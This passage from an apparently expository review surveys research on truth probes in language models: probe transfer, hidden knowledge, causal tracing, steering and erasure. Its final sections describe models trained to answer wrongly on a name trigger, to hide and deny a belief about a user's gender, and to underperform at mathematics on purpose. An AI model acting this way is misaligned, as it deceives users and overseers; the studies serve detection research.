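| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training data | Simple statements about six subjects | The model's own answers to one of seven question sets |
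| Test data | Statements joined by "and" or "or", exam and trivia questions, summaries | The other sets, which cover general knowledge, reading, biology and arithmetic |
| Standard of success | Better than chance | As good as a probe trained on the target task |
| Finding | Successful transfer to all of these tasks | Large losses for most pairs of tasks |

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, and many of Bao and colleagues' tests also depend on recalling facts. The probes that transferred worst involved biology and arithmetic.

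The two groups also judged success differently. Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter a model's trivia answers, which raised the share of correct answers from 55.3 to 64.1 percent. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of all the answers, which works out to about 93 percent of the correct ones and about 65 percent of the wrong ones. That is clearly better than chance, but the probe would be a poor safeguard for someone who needed to catch errors.

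Azizian and colleagues also report acceptance rates for probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. On average, these probes accepted 34 percent of wrong answers and 52 percent of correct ones. With a more cautious threshold, they accepted 9 percent of wrong answers but only 24 percent of correct ones.

Researchers still disagree about whether probes work best when trained on the target task. Azizian and colleagues got their best results that way. But Bao and colleagues found that on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes may have had too little data, with only about 4,000 examples spread over 57 fields.

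*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggests that transfer depends on the number of steps needed to check a statement as well as on its subject. It kept to facts about where cities are but made some statements harder, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The harder statements were also longer, which might explain some of the loss.

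A probe trained on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on statements about cities at layer 25. This transfer is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on a correlate of truth found only in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't rely on likelihood, because "52" is probably a more likely continuation than a wrong sum, just as "France" is more likely than "Australia" after "The city of Paris is in".

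### The spectrum hypothesis

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has some truth directions that work for one kind of statement, some that work for several and some that work for all. A probe trained on one kind may pick up a mixture of these directions, because nothing in its training data separates the general direction from the specific one. If so, its failure on other kinds would not show that the model lacks a general direction.

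They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but did little better than chance on two further sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them.

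The joint probe could succeed even if the model had no single representation of truth. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is higher for true statements about cities than for false ones, and the second number is higher for true sums than for false ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) works only for cities, and one with weights (0, 1) only for sums. A probe with weights (1, 1) works for both, although the model represents truth in two unrelated ways.

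Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A single probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than seven specialized ones, and adding the weights of separately trained probes gave about the same result. When they left a task out of the training data, the probe's performance on that task dropped substantially. If the model shared a representation across tasks, the probe should have transferred to the omitted one. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a sum of specialized ones and warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

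In the dishonest-person set, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A perfect truth probe would therefore score 0 on this set. The joint probe does well on both this set and ordinary facts, so it can't be detecting truth alone. It may be detecting something closer to whether a statement is what the situation calls for.

Ying and colleagues also found that training a model as a chat assistant changes how well probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on agreement with users in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Developers should therefore retest a probe on each new version of a model.

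### When different weights give the same ranking

Azizian and colleagues based much of their case on the cosine similarity between probes, which is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. But this measure can mislead when hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. If the second number in the hidden state never changes, however, both probes rank every statement identically.

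Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity.

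The 98 percent is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on that kind of data and ranks it almost perfectly, so a probe that closely agrees with it must also do well. The result shows that a wide angle between two probes is weak evidence that the model represents truth separately for each task, but it doesn't explain why some probes agree.

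### A recent attempt at a general factuality probe

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* considers three explanations for failed transfer. The labels may let a probe use shortcuts, the probe may be too simple, or the model may have no general signal of correctness. To deal with shortcuts, the researchers used the balanced "True" and "False" labels described earlier. They tested their TriviaQA probes on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

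| Probe on Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Balanced labels | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The probe that did better on TriviaQA transferred worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, though, because the two probes also read the hidden state at different tokens.

Across three models with two to three billion parameters, the balanced neural-network probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. Even at 0.74, a probe ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. The researchers conclude that the models have a transferable signal. That seems right for factual questions, where Azizian and colleagues also found transfer. But all three sets consist of factual questions, so the scores are not evidence that the signal extends to arithmetic.

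The researchers then reduced Gemma's hidden states to the 16 directions along which they varied most. A new probe kept 72 percent of the advantage over chance on TriviaQA but had no significant advantage on PopQA. Capturing the signal that transferred to obscure subjects required many more directions. Testing on TriviaQA alone would have hidden most of the loss.

### Typos, word order and added context

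In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of statements while trying to keep their meaning. They added typos, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and reordered the words in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). Unlike most researchers in this area, they trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come from using an old probe on an unfamiliar form.

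They measured how unusual each statement was for a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, and it is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20. On simple statements in their original form, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96, and their scores fell as alterations to the statements raised perplexity. The model's own answers about whether each statement was true got worse even faster. The decline was no gentler when the researchers used only exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

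Negation was an exception, since neural-network probes trained on negated statements separated true from false about as well as probes trained on plain ones. Haller and colleagues concluded that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe, not the model's representations, though they used newer models than Levinstein and Herrmann had.

Part of the decline may be reasonable, because a typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge a statement, and machine translation makes mistakes. The study has no human scores for comparison. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, also looked the most brittle when judged by neural-network probes, although larger models seemed slightly more robust when questioned directly. The 70B model's hidden states contain twice as many numbers as those of the 8B model, so a probe can more easily fit accidental patterns in its training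 data.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, kept the claim itself unchanged and added other claims before it. For a claim P that a model accepts, they defined

stability of P = claims x that leave P above the threshold for belief ÷ all claims x tried

A probe trained on sentences of the form "Given x, P" estimates how probable P is given x, where x is any other claim in the test set that the model doesn't reject. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo may be less stable.

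Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. These values depend heavily on how stability is estimated, so the rankings are more reliable than the exact numbers.

Dies and colleagues next paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability and had each model defend them against three challenges from a user. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge, and only 11 were clearly above zero.

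Stability concerns whether a model keeps a belief, not whether the belief would be true, so a stable belief can be unsafe. The model that names each country's most mentioned city could hold "Sydney is the capital of Australia" with perfect stability. Dies and colleagues similarly note that a false judgement that resists all counterevidence would be stable but not reliable.

### Ignorant model or wrong direction

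A probe can fail on new statements because the model doesn't represent whether they are true, or because the probe uses a direction that worked only for the statements it was trained on. For example, if a probe rates "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as more likely to be true than "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a different direction will help only if the model has stored which city is the capital.

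To tell these cases apart, the researcher can train a new probe on some of the new statements, test it on the rest, and ask the model the same questions directly.

| | The model answers correctly | The model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **The new probe succeeds** | The old probe followed the wrong direction. | The model has the information but doesn't use it, or the new probe reads a correlate. |
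| **The new probe fails** | The model has the information in a form or place that the probe can't read. | The model probably lacks the knowledge. |

Haller and colleagues' new probes succeeded on negations, which suggests that the earlier probes failed there because they used the wrong direction. The score of 0.82 on lists of five cities suggests that the wrong direction explains at least part of the failure there too. On typos, the new probes and the model's own answers both got worse, which suggests that the problem lies in the model. The cause is unresolved for sums with three operations. With one wording of the prompt, even a probe trained on these sums scored only 0.59, but the researchers didn't check whether the model could do them.

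A new probe's success also needs a control, because a flexible enough probe might learn to judge the statements by itself. Bao and colleagues replaced all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes on the random model scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, while probes on the real model scored 1.0, so the probes must rely on what the model learned in training. But the random model also contains no information about which statements are familiar, so this control can't rule out that the probes detect familiarity rather than truth.

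## Evidence from inside the computation: how right answers are produced

The probes described so far classify statements that a researcher supplies. Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model's own answer will be right. Even an accurate prediction doesn't show how the model reached the answer, so some researchers change the model's internal activity while it is answering and measure the effect on the output.

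### Ranking answers that the model never gives

A model may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones without choosing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured knowledge by how a model ranks many possible answers to the same question:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use hidden states. Their internal score came from a linear probe that uses the hidden state after a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They say a model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

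One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. When they ranked the answers by how likely Google's Gemma 2 9B was to generate them, the correct answer came out ahead in three pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability it gave to "True", the correct answer came out ahead in five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

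However, the probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so it rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. Like AUROC, K depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfect K doesn't mean that the probe would classify the correct answer as correct.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score (57 percent higher for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama). For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

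Comparing answers to a single question has an advantage over comparing separate statements, because the question's difficulty is the same for every candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also chose facts that are hard to guess. But K doesn't show what the ranking depends on. The model that names each country's most mentioned city would have a K of 1 for France, where Paris is the most mentioned city.

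### Does the probe read the model or the question?

Some questions, such as those about obscure people, are hard for every model. A probe could predict many of a model's mistakes just by recognizing such questions, so its success would not by itself show that the model can detect its own errors.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, fitted two kinds of probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One read the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the other read a different model's hidden states for the same question. If the model has private information about whether it will succeed, the probe on its own hidden states should predict more accurately.

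On the full sets of questions, it mostly didn't. But a pair of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. A signal of one model's success would therefore usually predict the other's too, which could conceal any private information.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes. A model's own probe now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, but it had no such advantage on mathematics.

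The advantage on factual questions was small. In a version of the experiment that included a fourth, larger model, the biggest average gain was 0.034, for Gemma on TriviaQA. The reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the best probe on another model, or about 0.56 and 0.48 at the best layer. The comparison also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since any signal of the other model's success is misleading on these questions. So there seems to be some private information about factual answers, but most of the probes' ordinary success doesn't depend on it.

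Studies of whether models can report their own internal states have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. The labels recorded how strongly a model favored a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a rival answer that the prompt supported, such as Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted two such sets of labels correctly 46 and 54 percent of the time. A simple classifier that received only the initial vectors for the two names, "France" and "Rome", was correct 50 and 55 percent of the time. The model could therefore have done the task without access to its hidden states.

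### Three steps from a name to an answer

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a three-step account of what happens between the prompt and the output, which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose the prompt is "The name of the spouse of Marie Curie is".

1. In the early layers, the hidden states at the tokens of Curie's name gain information about her.
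2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the detail that the prompt asks for, and "Pierre" becomes the likely next word.

Blocking attention provides some evidence for the second step. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by as much as 60 percent.

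The account does not specify what kind of information about Curie the model uses. The model may have stored the fact that she married Pierre, or it may have learned only that their names often appear together. Suppose a model completes "The name of the spouse of Ada Lovelace is" with "Charles Babbage". Lovelace was married to William King, but many texts mention her with Babbage because of their work on his computing machine. A model that always named the person most often mentioned with the subject would be right about Curie and wrong about Lovelace, and it would produce both answers through the same three steps.

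### Blocking attention from the subject

Cheang and colleagues set out to separate errors of this kind from others. They wrote 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and recorded how two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed them. They then blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name and compared each model's next-token probabilities before and after.

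They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q the set after blocking, and M the average of the two,

shift = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the shift is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 0.69 if P and Q have no tokens in common. If the model gives "Pierre" 90 percent and "Paul" 10 percent before blocking, and the reverse afterwards, the shift is 0.37.

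A large shift means the output depended heavily on the name. Cheang and colleagues used the average shift among correct answers as their threshold and sorted the answers into three classes.

| Class | Rule | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct, whatever the shift | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Errors driven by association | Wrong, with a shift above the threshold | 1,406 | 1,284 |
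| Other errors | Wrong, with a shift no higher than the threshold | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The answer "Charles Babbage" would probably be an error driven by association. If a model had no information about a person and gave a common name as the father's, that would probably be a different kind of error.

They next tested how well five signals separate each class of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

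| Signal | Errors driven by association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals detect the other errors well, but the last two are useless for errors driven by association, and the hidden states are only a little better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. The page views support this reading, because they measure a person's fame and come from outside the model, yet detect the other errors almost as well as the hidden states do.

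This matters most for famous people. Among the least popular subjects, 1 percent of LLaMA's answers were errors driven by association and 94 percent were other errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 14 and 34 percent, so almost three in ten errors were of the kind that the signals mostly miss.

Training also affected the two classes of error differently. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. When the wrong answers were errors driven by association, the model went on to refuse only 33 percent of new questions of that kind. When they were other errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but it also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

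Correct answers and errors driven by association look similar partly because an error had to depend heavily on the subject to count as driven by association. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention. As a separate check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and found that both mattered about as much for these errors as for correct answers.

The AUROC of 0.69 is also better than chance, so the hidden states contain some information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers. This is compatible with the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their probe read the hidden state after each candidate answer and compared candidates for the same question, while Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions.

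### Lucky truths among the correct answers

Cheang and colleagues define a correct answer of the first class as reliably stored knowledge that the model recalls. But their procedure assigns answers to this class by checking only whether they are correct. It sorts only the errors by how much they depend on the subject.

Because the threshold is the average shift among correct answers, some correct answers must fall below it unless they all have the same shift. The average doesn't determine how many do. Shifts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.4, with one below the average, while shifts of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 also average 0.4, with two below. If the answers below the threshold had been wrong, Cheang and colleagues would have classed them as other errors, which they describe as having little to do with what the model has learned about the subject.

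These answers may be true by luck. A model that gives a common first name for an obscure person's father will sometimes be right. But a low shift doesn't prove luck. An answer just below the threshold may still depend strongly on the subject, and a model might make the answer likely in more than one way, so blocking one has little effect. Asking the same question about other people with equally obscure names would help to tell these cases apart.

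A high shift doesn't exclude luck either. If a model says "Pierre Curie" only because his name often appears with Marie Curie's, blocking her name will change the output a lot. The answer will count as recalled fact, although the same method produced "Charles Babbage" for Lovelace. This could be one reason the detectors did so badly. If many correct answers come from association, the two groups of answers that the detectors were meant to separate have the same origin.

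In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted correct answers by how the model could have produced them. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study fact recall. For 510 of them, the model could have found the answer from a cue in the subject's name or the wording of the prompt. For example, a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. About 365 of the facts were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the facts. A cue shows only that the model could have used it, so 510 isn't a count of lucky answers.

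They then built new sets of prompts in which the source of the answer was clearer. For recall, they chose correct and consistent answers about well-known subjects, with no detectable cue. For answers based on cues, they invented subjects that no training text could have described, such as "Hirashima Hideyoshi", for whom GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the country of citizenship. A third set contained guesses that changed with the wording of the prompt.

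When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the subject, the probability of the model's answer fell by about 80 percent in the recall set and about 40 percent for guesses, but hardly fell for answers based on cues. The last result is odd for "Hirashima Hideyoshi", since a Japanese-sounding name can only work as a cue if the model processes it. But the cue set also included answers based only on the prompt's wording, which may have hidden the effect of the names.

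They also used causal tracing, which shows where a model processes the subject. The researcher corrupts the subject's name, restores the original hidden state at one token and layer, and measures

share recovered = (probability after restoring − probability when corrupted) ÷ (original probability − probability when corrupted)

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring one hidden state brings it back to 0.5, the recovered share is one half. In the recall set, the recovered share had a clear peak in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. The other two sets had no peak there. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed the three sets in about equal parts, the peak reappeared in the average. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even if most of the answers have another source.

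A small neural network given the causal-tracing results distinguished recall, cues, guesses and ordinary text with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. Someone could try the same approach on the correct answers in Cheang and colleagues' data. But the models in this study are old, and newer ones may rely less on names.

### A readable signal may go unused

The experiments so far test what an answer depends on. A probe's success can't show this, because a model need not use everything its hidden states contain. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute the answer from h₁ alone. If h₂ happens to be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, a probe on h₂ will classify every statement correctly, but the model would give the same answers if h₂ were always 0. Hidden states carry a lot of information from the input, so some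 of it may well have no effect on a particular answer.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a possible case in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of these (45 percent), but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

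That subtraction compares different things, because AUROC concerns the order of cases, while the share of hazards flagged also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. The data also contain a correlate. A physician wrote half of the descriptions, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous. The other half were real messages from patients, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A probe that recognized nothing except who had written the text would have an AUROC of

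(1 + 132/144 − 68/256)/2 = 0.83

so writing style could explain much of the probe's success.

Other researchers have looked for information that a model contains but doesn't use when it makes a mistake. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When the model was wrong, a probe still found the right value 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times as often as chance.

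If a probe finds the right answer in the hidden state when the model answers wrongly, that alone doesn't show that the model had the right answer and ignored it. Suppose there are only two options, A and B. Whenever the model wrongly chooses A, the right answer is B. A probe trained only on errors can therefore score 100 percent by reading the model's choice and reversing it, even if the hidden state contains nothing else about the right answer. With 50 options, simple reversal isn't enough, but a regular pattern in the mistakes would still help. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses an information-theoretic counterexample to argue that success on errors alone can't show that the output left information out.

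They also compared two ways of finding the right answer when a model erred late in training, one using the final hidden state and the other using only the model's scores for the candidate answers. They detected no advantage for the hidden state, so the useful information may already have been in the scores. This fits a finding in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that models often give correct answers a high probability without choosing them. In such cases, the model may have used the information but given it too little weight.

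### Steering and erasure

To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers can change the signal and look for an effect on the output. In this way they can examine the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs. Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state h with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Erasure removes the part of h that lies along a direction. In its simplest form, for a direction u of length 1,

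h′ = h − (u · h)u

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), erasure gives (0, 4), and steering along u with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4). Steering adds the same vector to every case, so the differences between cases remain. Erasure removes the differences along u, so no later layer can use them. Either change might disturb the model in ways unrelated to the signal, so researchers compare the results with those for random directions.

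Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention to make models catch hazards they had missed. The best one added a direction to Qwen's hidden states at high strength. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught before. At a tenth of that strength, the direction corrected 5 missed hazards, and a random direction corrected 7.

This is weak evidence that Qwen ignores the signal the probe read, because the steering used a different direction. The steering direction ran from the average missed hazard to the average detected hazard, and its cosine similarity with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50. A direct test would have steered along that direction instead.

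*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used both probing and steering on Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer on medical exam questions that it usually gets right. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7 percent from always choosing the more common class. Liu tried to prevent the failures by steering the model in 29 different ways on 1,273 questions, but its accuracy hardly changed.

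When Liu erased the signal, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. This suggests that the model uses the signal, although steering alone would have suggested otherwise. Liu's explanation for the two results is that the signal is entangled with others. About 88 percent of its direction overlapped with the one that separates correct from incorrect answers in general. Erasing it therefore removed information that the model needed for the task, and steering by a fixed amount couldn't repair one kind of failure without affecting everything else along the same direction.

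The loss of accuracy shows that the model uses something along this direction, which may not be the feature the probe was trained to detect. If erasing the direction had no effect, the result would be just as hard to interpret, because the model might hold the same information elsewhere in the hidden state.

### Five criteria for a truth direction

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine interventions with the tests of earlier probes. They name five criteria for a direction that is supposed to represent truth and concentrate on four of them:

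- **Correlation:** a probe that uses the direction classifies new statements on the same subject correctly.
- **Generalization:** the probe also works on other subjects.
- **Manipulation:** moving the hidden state along the direction changes the model's output.
- **Locality:** the change mainly affects words that matter to the truth of the statement.

The fifth is selectivity. They tested several probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean.

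Some of the statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned whether such a statement is true, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label it "neither". Most truth probes classify every statement as either true or false. Such a probe could be right by luck about a real but obscure town on which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, has a third class for these statements and uses every token of a sentence instead of only the last.

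For the manipulation test, they stopped a statement just before the word that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the hidden state towards truth and then away from it, and recorded how the log-probability of the correct word ("Latvia") and of a random control of the same length changed each time. The effect specific to the correct word is

effect = (C₊ − C₋) − (R₊ − R₋)

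where C is the change for the correct word, R is the change for the control, and the signs give the direction of the push. Suppose that the push towards truth raises the two log-probabilities by 0.6 and 0.2, and the push away from truth lowers them by 0.5 and 0.1. The effect is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide the effect by the standard deviation of the variation left unexplained, so that they can compare models. If that were 2, the result would be 0.4.

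At the strongest push, the average effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a simpler method that takes the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. The formula uses the absolute value, so these figures give the size of the effect but not its sign. The method of Bürger and colleagues, which allows for negation, reached 0.411 but did poorly on correlation and generalization. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that this method found a direction that affects the output but does not reliably track truth.

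Because the control is a random word, the test also cannot rule out that the direction promotes familiar associations rather than true answers. "Latvia" is both the correct answer and the country that texts most often mention with Riga. A direction that made familiar associations more likely would raise the probability of "Latvia" much more than that of a random word, and so would pass the test. A stricter test would compare the correct answer with a more familiar wrong one, such as "Canberra" with "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

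### What an intervention can't show about a belief's origin

Suppose the model that names each country's most mentioned city stores its choice as an internal mark. Researchers find the mark on Paris and move it to Lyon. The model then answers "Lyon", and nothing else in its output changes. If they block attention from the word "France", the answer changes as well. They would get the same results with a model that had put its mark on Paris because it had learned where the French government is based. The interventions show that the answer depends on the mark, but not why the mark was on Paris.

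Goldman's newspaper reader, who believed the truth only by overlooking a misprint, is in a similar position. An experimenter who could erase the reader's memory of the article would find that the belief depended on that memory. The result would be the same if the newspaper had printed the report correctly, so the experimenter could not detect the luck this way.

Interventions are better at finding false steps within the computation. For the question about the currency of Beethoven's native country, a researcher could replace a hidden state for "Austria" with one for "Switzerland", just as a tester can edit a written step. If the answer changes from "the euro" to "the Swiss franc", the model was relying on the false lemma that Austria was Beethoven's native country. The researcher can check that the lemma is false without knowing how the model acquired it.

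When a stored answer is true, researchers have no such error to find. Asking related questions, such as one about Australia, may expose the rule behind the answer, unless the model has also memorized the exceptions. If that fails, researchers have to look at what the model learned from, either by tracing its training texts or by planting facts in them.

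## Evidence from training: planted facts, small artificial worlds and traced sources

When a language model gives a true answer, it is usually because people wrote the fact down because it was true, and the model learned it from what they wrote. But a writer may state something that is true only by chance, and a model may base its answer on something other than the sentences that state the fact. Outsiders can rarely check for either problem in a commercial model, because its training text is enormous and often secret.

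Researchers who train a model themselves know what they taught it. They can also teach another model something different and see whether its answer changes, which directly tests whether the answer depends on the training text. No experiment on the model can test the link between the text and the facts, because that link depends on the writers.

### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes when a prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained Alice. They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 trained models. In the addition set, for example, a model answering for Bob learned to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high.

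They tested whether a probe could recover the right answer while the model was giving Bob's. They fitted probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the models' own answers. With Alice in the prompt, the models' answers to hard questions scored 0.80, so the probe recovered much of that performance. Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, some followed the model's output instead of the truth.

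One of the sets resembles the example of the invented model that names each country's most mentioned city. The questions are whether a city is the capital of its state or province, but with Bob in the prompt, the models learned to say whether it is the region's most populous city. On the hard questions, the models' answers scored 0.86 against the true capitals with either Alice or Bob in the prompt, so no one could have told from these scores which name was there. The hard questions were about the smallest cities, most of which are probably neither capitals nor the largest in their region, so the wrong rule usually gave the right answer.

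Mallen and Belrose also built a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the probes' scores across layers. It distinguished hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice with an average AUROC of up to 0.94, without training on any examples with Bob. Such a detector could reveal that a model has switched to another way of answering, even when the answer is right. But it can only detect a switch, and Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth and go wrong only on questions that people can't check. They left that case to later researchers.

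### Belief or conditioned reflex

Training a model to say something doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Cooney, Africa and Irving discuss this problem in *Did you lie?*. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might now believe it is green, or might have learned the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, and in most families they found little evidence of the beliefs the models were supposed to be hiding.

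The researchers then trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of these act on the belief that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. To make them, they wrote an instruction describing the behaviour, collected responses to it, and discarded those whose written reasoning didn't show the belief. They then trained the model on the remaining responses without the instruction.

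To test whether the belief extended beyond the training examples, the researchers gave the models new tasks that depended on it indirectly. One was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 assumed the intended gender 60 percent of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so 78 percent of the time. Other models, trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new problems.

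The planted gender belief can also be true by accident. If the user is a woman, the model's feminine "contente" is correct, but the model would have written the same word for a man. This isn't a Gettier case, because the model had no evidence of the user's gender.

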